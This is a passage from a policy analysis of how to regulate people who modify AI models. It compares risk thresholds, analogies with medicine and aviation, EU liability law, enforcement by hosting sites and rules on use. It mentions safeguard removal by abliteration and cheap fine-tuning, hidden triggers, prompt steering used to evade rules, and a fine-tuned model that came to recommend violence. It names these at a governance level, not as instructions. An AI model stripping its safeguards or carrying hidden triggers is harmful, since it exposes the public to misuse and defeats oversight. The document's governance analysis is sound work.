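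It also does not distinguish between published and unpublished models. The person in example 2 therefore has to register a file that nobody else can use, and the authority has no way to find out if they fail to. In example 3, publication matters only at the last stage. A publisher cannot confine a model that anyone can download, and downloaders can remove new safeguards as easily as the old ones. The publisher would have to show that the altered model is not dangerous. If it is dangerous, the duty amounts to a ban on publishing it. Williams and colleagues do not say whether the publisher could argue that thousands of similar copies are already online.

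10a Labs counted about 338 new models a month with their safeguards removed, so full compliance would bring in around 4,000 registrations a year. Registering that many models looks manageable, but judging an argument about acceptable risk for each one would be much harder.

The test doesn't fit Example 5 well, because the agent makes the changes and the owner may not know about them until morning, if at all. An owner who reads the agent's records could acquire duties that an owner who ignores them would avoid.

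### Comparing the measures of risk

According to Williams and colleagues, a good measure tracks risk, is easy to apply, is hard to game and does not cover too many people. No single measure meets all four criteria.

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses | Can the modifier know it beforehand? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modifier's size (revenue or staff) | Companies that can afford compliance | Every individual, however dangerous the change | Yes |
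| Cost of the change | Large commercial projects | Abliteration and 20-cent fine-tuning | Roughly |
| Computation | Long retraining that adds broad abilities | Cheap changes, and new software around the model | Yes, with the standard formula |
| Amount of data | Long fine-tuning | Ten harmful examples; edits that use no data | Yes |
| Kind of data | Training on dangerous subjects, such as weapons-related biology | Harmless-looking data that weakens safeguards | Yes, if someone reads the data |
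| Type of change | Deliberate removal of safeguards | Accidental damage, and how far a change goes | The intention, but not the full effect |
| New abilities | Dangerous improvements, whatever the method | Lost refusals and harmful tendencies | No, only by testing afterwards |
| Manner of release | How many people the model could reach | Private misuse, theft and later uploads | Yes |

The case for sorting modifications by compute is strongest when the concern is general ability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) compares several models that were fine-tuned with less than a tenth of their original training compute. Some became much better at narrow tasks, but the paper notes that fine-tuning seldom raises general ability much. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to find someone who is effectively building a new model, but it is poorly suited to finding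 someone who is making an existing model more dangerous.

The amount of data misses similar risks but is easier for a hobbyist to count. Williams and colleagues suggest it as an alternative for modifiers who can't work out how much computing they used.

People can get around a rule based on the type of change by choosing a different technique. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes a company that steers a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it. The effect might be the same, but the company could argue that it had not substantially modified the model. A rule about safeguards is harder to evade this way if it covers every method of defeating them.

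New abilities come closest to what an authority wants to know, but finding them requires testing the model after the change, and an individual may not be able to afford a good test. For private modifiers, the most useful facts are how capable the original model was, whether the modifier removed its safeguards, and whether the result is public. All three are known before release. The Oxford test uses the first two, and would fit private modifiers better if it also used the third.

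### Medicines and certified aircraft

Williams and colleagues support their approach with examples from other industries. In the EU and Britain, a company can make minor changes to an approved medicine, such as small adjustments to manufacturing, by notifying the authorities. It needs approval before making changes that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. A company that makes a generic copy must show that the copy is equivalent to the original. By analogy, a modifier could notify an authority of small changes and show that a heavily modified model is as safe as the original.

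The comparison with medicines does not hold for equivalence. A laboratory can check that two tablets contain the same dose of the same substance, but two models can agree on every question in a test and still behave differently on the next one, as the experiments with hidden triggers showed. Regulators also struggle with software that changes after approval. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) cites audits of medical AI submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration, including submissions with pre-approved plans for later changes. The audits found that manufacturers often left out technical details needed to judge reliability. Hobbyists, who lack the compliance departments that companies have, are unlikely to document their changes better.

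Aviation regulators divide modifications in a similar way. A company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft must get a supplemental certificate, which covers the effect on the whole aircraft as well as the new part. Minor changes face lighter rules, and a fundamental redesign may need certification as a new aircraft. Assessing the whole system also suits AI, because training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on other tasks. But a mechanic has to fit the wingtips to each aircraft, and the regulator can ground every aircraft that has them, whereas nobody can withdraw a model from use once strangers have downloaded it.

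A more modest idea comes from EU food law, which requires businesses to be able to name who supplied a product to them and whom they supplied. A modifier could similarly record the original model and the changes, which takes minutes, but could not name the recipients of a model published for anonymous download. Existing records are poor. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one important description missing or wrong. Outsiders can't always work out a model's ancestry either. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can erase the traces by which people recognise an original model from its pictures.

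### Amateur-built aircraft

These industries mostly consist of companies, but American aviation law also has a category for hobbyists. The Federal Aviation Administration's page *Amateur-Built Aircraft* defines the category as aircraft whose major portion was built by people working "solely for their own education or recreation". The builder can get an experimental certificate for an aircraft that does not meet the standards for ordinary ones.

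In return, the builder accepts paperwork and limits on use. The FAA's *Airworthiness Certification for Amateur-Built Aircraft* calls for registration, a construction log, photographs or drawings, and a notarised statement that the aircraft qualifies. Under the regulation reproduced in LegalFix's *Aircraft having experimental certificates*, the aircraft must then stay within an assigned area until the builder has shown that it is controllable and has no hazardous features. Even after that, it needs the FAA's permission to fly over densely populated areas or in congested airways, according to Midwest Flyer's *Understanding Experimental Aircraft Limitations*. The owner also can't use it for airline service. An FAA order (2000) requires a notice warning passengers that the aircraft "does not comply with federal safety regulations for standard aircraft".

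The FAA therefore demands less proof that an amateur's design is safe, and limits how many other people the amateur can endanger. The equivalent for the agent in example 5 would be a log of its changes, a restricted environment until it had passed some tests, and a warning label before anyone else used it. Even a log seems excessive for the letters in example 1, because a failure of the model would not endanger other people.

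The rules also prevent companies from posing as hobbyists. In one case in the FAA's certification guide, *AC 20-27G*, the builder of a partly finished kit could pay others to do less than 10% of the work. An exemption for private modifiers could similarly depend on who paid for the modification.

The parallel supports light duties for individuals more than it supports a complete exemption. However, it fails because people can copy software at almost no cost. A person who spends three years building an aircraft has only one, and anyone else who uses the same plans has to build and register their own. An uploaded model can have a million copies in circulation within weeks, and nobody has to register any of them.

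A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters:

expected harms = chance of harm per copy × number of copies

If an amateur aircraft has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring a bystander, the expected number of injuries is 0.001. If each copy of a model has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a comparable injury but people download it a million times, the expected number is 10, which is 10,000 times as high even though each copy is 100 times safer than the aircraft.

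Amateur builders also usually fly their own aircraft, so they have a strong reason to make them safe, whereas people who publish models may never hear about the harm those models cause. An aircraft is also hard to hide, but nobody else can see a model on a home computer. The FAA's limits on use therefore transfer best to models that stay in one place, although an authority would find the limits hardest to enforce on those models.

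### Who pays when a modified model does harm

An authority can make modifiers pay for damage they cause without regulating them beforehand. The European Union's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers software placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, a date set by a correction in May. Under the directive, someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer.

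If no product safety rule sets a threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. Abliteration is so well known that any competent risk assessment would foresee it. Under a literal reading of this fallback rule, a business that sold an abliterated model might therefore not count as a new manufacturer. A court might well avoid that result, but the seller could cite the wording in its defence.

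Most hobbyists fall under the directive's exclusion for non-commercial open-source software. The directive also covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. Someone defamed by a modified chatbot would have to rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault.

A modifier who counts as a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part that the modification did not affect. That works for a car with new headlights, but a fine-tuned model has no such separate parts, since changing some weights can affect any answer. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose testing the original and modified models together as a practical substitute. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, the modifier is responsible. If both produce it often enough to rule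 out chance, the original developer is responsible too. Open-weight models can be compared this way as long as someone keeps a copy of the original.

Original developers can try to shift the cost by contract. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests licences that restrict modifications and require modifiers to reimburse the developer for any fine their breach causes. Such terms can conflict with open-source licences, and the AI Act's exemptions for open models depend on users being free to modify the models. A contract also cannot take away an injured person's rights under the directive.

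Liability therefore works best against businesses with assets or insurance, and hardly at all against anyone who uploads anonymously.

### Rival ways of sorting

Hacker and Holweg also propose an alternative to the three questions. They would keep the EU's one-third threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured look at who a change could harm and how badly. A change would be substantial if it crossed the threshold or if the scan found a major risk. They would normally treat new instructions, access to ordinary documents and light fine-tuning as minor. Training on biased or risky data and removing safeguards from the weights would both be substantial.

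Substantial changes would require a risk evaluation proportionate to the change. Minor ones would require only the scan and some documentation, and ordinary liability would apply. Modifiers would therefore have some duties, but fewer than providers do.

The scheme's advantages over the Oxford test are that it depends less on what the modifier knew and can catch dangerous changes to models well behind the frontier. But it requires everyone within its scope to do some work, even for harmless changes. A scan also relies on thinking through a change, which is a poor way to predict how fine-tuning will affect a model. For example, few people would have guessed that training on insecure code could lead a model to recommend violence.

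*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) instead recommends that modifiers test a model's safety after any fine-tuning, at a minimum on a few key scenarios, and record the results and the model's ancestry in a "Safety Card". Publishers could do this in an hour or two, and the card would help whoever modifies the model next, but it would not prevent or detect false entries.

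Afdideh and colleagues sort 48 techniques by what they change, their goal, the data they need, how long the change lasts, how much of the model it affects and the kind of model. The scheme describes changes but does not rank them by danger. It would make a decent registration form, particularly because it distinguishes an instruction that lasts for one conversation from a permanent change to the weights.

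### Control at hosting sites

If publication matters as much as the comparison with aircraft suggests, the hosting sites are the obvious place to act. But evidence from image generators suggests that these sites do not reliably enforce their own policies. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites and found 23,947 image models whose descriptions advertised uses that the sites' policies prohibit or restrict. The most popular model had more than 19 million downloads.

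That total overstates the danger because it counts versions and copies separately, relies on sorting by a language model, and includes models involving copyright or similar infringement, which make up about 38% of the models. Most were for sexual content, much of which is legal in many countries. But the language model also put 1,105 in a category for sexual content involving minors.

Removing a model from one site often failed to make it unavailable. About 41% of the models had copies or listings on other sites, and 12% were still accessible after the original site banned them. Many could be found through CivArchive, an index that links to files stored elsewhere and has no published content policy. When the large hosting site Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025, a large number of these models appeared on CivArchive the next day.

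Sites also have different rules. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that Hugging Face prohibited models of identifiable people made without their consent, while Civitai's policy at the time did not explicitly prohibit them. Wang and colleagues call in general terms for sites to coordinate and share intelligence about threats. Sites could, for example, share lists of banned files. A small change to a file can defeat an exact match, so the sites would need to compare models by more than their digital fingerprints.

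Hosting sites can still reduce harm without stopping every copy. Removing a model makes it harder to find, and casual users may give up. Determined users probably won't, so removal is more useful against fake intimate images than against a terrorist group looking for one particular model.

### Rules on use

In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert proposes spreading duties among everyone who could prevent harm. Model developers would be responsible for testing and release, hosting sites for accurate information about a model's origin, product builders for what their products can do, and users for deliberate misuse. Buytaert once wanted an equivalent of drug approval for software, but now thinks cars are a better comparison. The government sets safety standards for car manufacturers, tests drivers separately, and punishes drunk driving regardless of the make of car.

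This approach leaves the first two examples alone unless the owner does something harmful, and no one has to decide whether a modification was substantial. It also works well for agents, because the most important decision is often what an agent may access. For example, giving an agent a bank password creates more risk than most fine-tuning does.

Buytaert's division of labour fits private modifiers less well, because one person may alter a model, publish it, build an agent around it and use it. That person would have several sets of duties, with nobody else in the chain to notice a mistake. Punishing misuse also requires the police to find the person responsible, and an offline model leaves few records. For harms that no punishment could repair, Buytaert accepts that a government may sometimes have to block a release.
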